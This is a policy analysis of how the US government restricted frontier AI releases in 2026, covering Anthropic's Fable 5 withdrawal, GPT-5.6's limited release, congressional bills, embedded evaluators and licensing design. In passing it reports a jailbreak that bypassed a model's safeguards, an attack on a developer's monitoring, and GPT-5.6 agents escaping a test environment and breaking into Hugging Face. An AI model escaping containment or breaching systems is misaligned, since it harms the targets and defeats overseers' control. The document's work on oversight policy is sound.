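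The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent letters of this kind fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

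Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

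Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though at first only some American organisations could use Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms from the commerce secretary's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

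Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The company said it didn't want this process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

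### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. Conner had argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, but officials now set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and influence when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and future developers will remember both cases.

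The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC that it does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute authorizing them, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

That objection fits the June order but does not account for what happened next. The directive to Anthropic probably rested on a statute, even if Congress wrote that statute for other purposes. OpenAI agreed to a request, which leaves a court little to block. Conner therefore seems right about how the government treated these two companies. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system, though. Outsiders can't easily tell what has happened since, because the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework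 in early August and did not publish it.

Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety testing because the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

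### The threat as a penalty default

Anthropic's case resembles a regulatory penalty default more closely than anything in SB 53 or the EU's Code does. The government imposed a severe restriction, then replaced it with lighter conditions once Anthropic had supplied evidence and promised more. The case also resembles the habitat permits that some Californian landowners compared to extortion, because the government enforced the restriction suddenly and against one company.

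The threat is strong because a delayed release is so expensive. Let *D* be what a delay costs a developer, *c* the cost of producing evidence about the model, and *g* the amount by which that evidence raises the chance of a prompt release. The developer produces the evidence if

*g* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose a developer would earn $10 million a day from a new model. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, and a delay of that length would cost the developer $190 million. If tests costing $5 million raise the chance of a prompt release from 60% to 90%, they save an expected $57 million (0.3 × $190 million). SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is a much weaker incentive.

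But the incentive depends on *g* as well as *D*. If officials decide mainly on other grounds, and the same tests raise the chance only from 60% to 62%, the tests are worth $3.8 million and the developer skips them. Critics suspect that evidence counts for too little. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the June decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

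Even when officials do care about evidence, an unwritten threshold distorts how much of it they get. Suppose they will accept a set of tests costing $5 million, $20 million or $60 million, each equally likely, and the developer has one chance to guess which. A developer facing a $190 million delay does best to buy the most expensive set, because buying the middle one would cost

20 + 1/3 × 190 ≈ 83 million dollars

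on average. If officials published the standard, it would spend about $28 million on average. A smaller developer whose delay would cost $19 million does best to buy the cheapest set and take a two-thirds chance of a delay. Secrecy therefore makes the largest companies produce more evidence than officials need and gets little from the rest.

Developers have less incentive to disclose unfavorable findings. The tests in these examples help the developer, whereas Amazon's report led to the withdrawal of a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), the same kind of information that led to the withdrawal in June. Unless developers know which findings will lead to a ban, their staff have a reason not to search thoroughly for problems.

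Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that could help. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion because weaker public models could do the same. A government that adopted such a scale could say in advance which scores would lead to restrictions, but it should not let the companies it regulates do the scoring.

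The government also learns little from pre-release review about what happens inside a company. Two days after GPT-5.6's public launch, agents including Sol, its strongest version, began breaking into Hugging Face. By reviewing the model's hacking ability, the government could have predicted that it was capable of this, but not that OpenAI's test environment would fail to contain it.

### Three proposals in Congress

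Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would give the government's role a firmer legal basis, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, reports that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What silence would cost the developer |
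|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published reports, incident reports and, from larger developers, audits | It would break the law, but could release the model unless the government stepped in |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | It could not lawfully release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Access for government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators might find the information anyway, and the developer would be liable for its model's unintended actions against others |

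The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July resembles SB 53, but with a much stronger emergency power. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents, including any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, initially for 45 days, and defying the order could cost $10 million a day. But the secretary would first have to find in writing that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Developers could make that harder by concealing evidence of the risk, so the emergency power gives them little reason to disclose it. The July version also gave the regulator no power to demand documents.

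Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses the default, much as REACH did for chemicals. A developer needs the government's approval to launch a model, so it can't launch if it discloses nothing. This would make developers disclose information more reliably than a fine would, if the regulator states which tests count. If it doesn't, the law could reproduce the uncertainty of June 2026. Courts might also treat a ban on releasing software as a restriction on speech, in which case the law would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal.

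The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, relies less on what developers choose to report. Liability would give them a reason to find dangers before an outsider gets hurt, and on-site evaluators would make those dangers harder to hide. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Registration would be a lighter condition for market access. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national registry that Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023. To sell an advanced model, a developer would have to tell the government in confidence how it had trained and tested the model and what it knew about the risks, but the model would not have to pass any test. Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so they would do much of the enforcement.

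A developer would know exactly how to satisfy this rule, which avoids the guessing problem. However, the government could suspend a registration if it learned of a serious danger, so a developer could still lose its sales by reporting honestly. Hadfield leaves open whether the rule should cover models that a business uses only internally.

### Evaluators inside companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own safety researchers have. Banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site.

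Such evaluators do not have to wait for the company to decide what is worth reporting. They can also look for problems the company has not noticed, as METR's researcher did when attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but much will depend on the terms. During the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

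Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A company could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the missing material affected their conclusions. A company that refused a request for access would have to explain why. These are good terms, but a company that volunteers can drop them when they become inconvenient. A law could make them binding. It could also require evaluators to report serious unresolved problems to the government, a step Charnock and colleagues recommend as the practice matures.

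### Licences that only compliant developers want

A regulator may be able to learn something about a model from whether its developer applies for a licence. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study rules under which a developer pays to enter the market and earns more or less depending on how its model performs in tests. The terms are meant to let a developer expect a profit if its model complies with the regulator's requirements and a loss if it doesn't, so that developers of non-compliant models stay out.

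Suppose a model meets the legal standard if it gives dangerous help in response to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A licence costs $10 million. The regulator then sends the model 299 randomly chosen harmful requests. If the model refuses them all, the developer can sell it and earn $200 million, but if it fails even once, the developer earns nothing.

A developer whose model fails 1% of the time expects to earn

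200 × 0.99^299 ≈ 9.9 million dollars,

which is less than the fee, so it doesn't apply. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the developer expects about $148 million and applies. The regulator does not need to ask either developer for its failure rate. As with the mill owners under *Hadley*, the terms lead each kind of developer to identify itself.

The amounts have to be set according to how much the model could earn. If it could earn $20 billion, a developer whose model has a 1% failure rate would risk $10 million for a 5% chance of passing. The regulator could deter the developer by raising the number of requests to 757.

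A more awkward problem is that a developer can satisfy a rule with several parts by mixing models that each violate it. Suppose a model may fail at most 6% of requests about biology and at most 6% of requests about hacking. One model fails 10% of the biology requests and none of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. But if the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, its service fails only 5% of each kind and complies, although neither model has improved.

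Singh and colleagues prove that a licence of this kind can work perfectly only if mixing non-compliant models never produces a compliant one. Formally, the set of non-compliant test results must be closed and convex. Otherwise, the regulator must admit some bad providers or exclude some good ones. Regulators would often face this choice with frontier AI, because laws on it usually cover several dangers at once.

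The design also assumes that developers know how their own models will perform. It works better for dangers that testers can sample hundreds of times, such as harmful answers, than for rare ones, such as an agent escaping from a test. It does not apply to models that developers never sell.

### Delay, capture and leaks

The delays so far have been fairly short. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and such a pause can give defenders a useful head start. A recall is more disruptive because customers have already built products on the model. Reviewing Fable 5 against a published standard before 9 June would have been much better than withdrawing it three days after launch. But the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks, so more time alone might not have prevented the dispute.

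Political abuse seems the greater danger. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were already fighting in court. In *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a model before an election. Nobody has shown that either kind of favouritism has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect. Companies could also capture the process, since Anthropic has offered to supply evaluations and tools that the government could use across the industry.

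Publishing the standard and the reasons for each decision, and letting developers appeal to a court, would reduce these risks without revealing how to attack a model. The government could keep the test questions classified while disclosing what kinds of ability they measure and what score leads to a restriction.

Leaks are harder to prevent. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber threat information could attract attackers. Embedded evaluators may see even more secrets, including some they were not looking for, but they can read most of them on the developer's own machines. An agency that reviews information there and takes away only what it needs for a decision has less that could be stolen.
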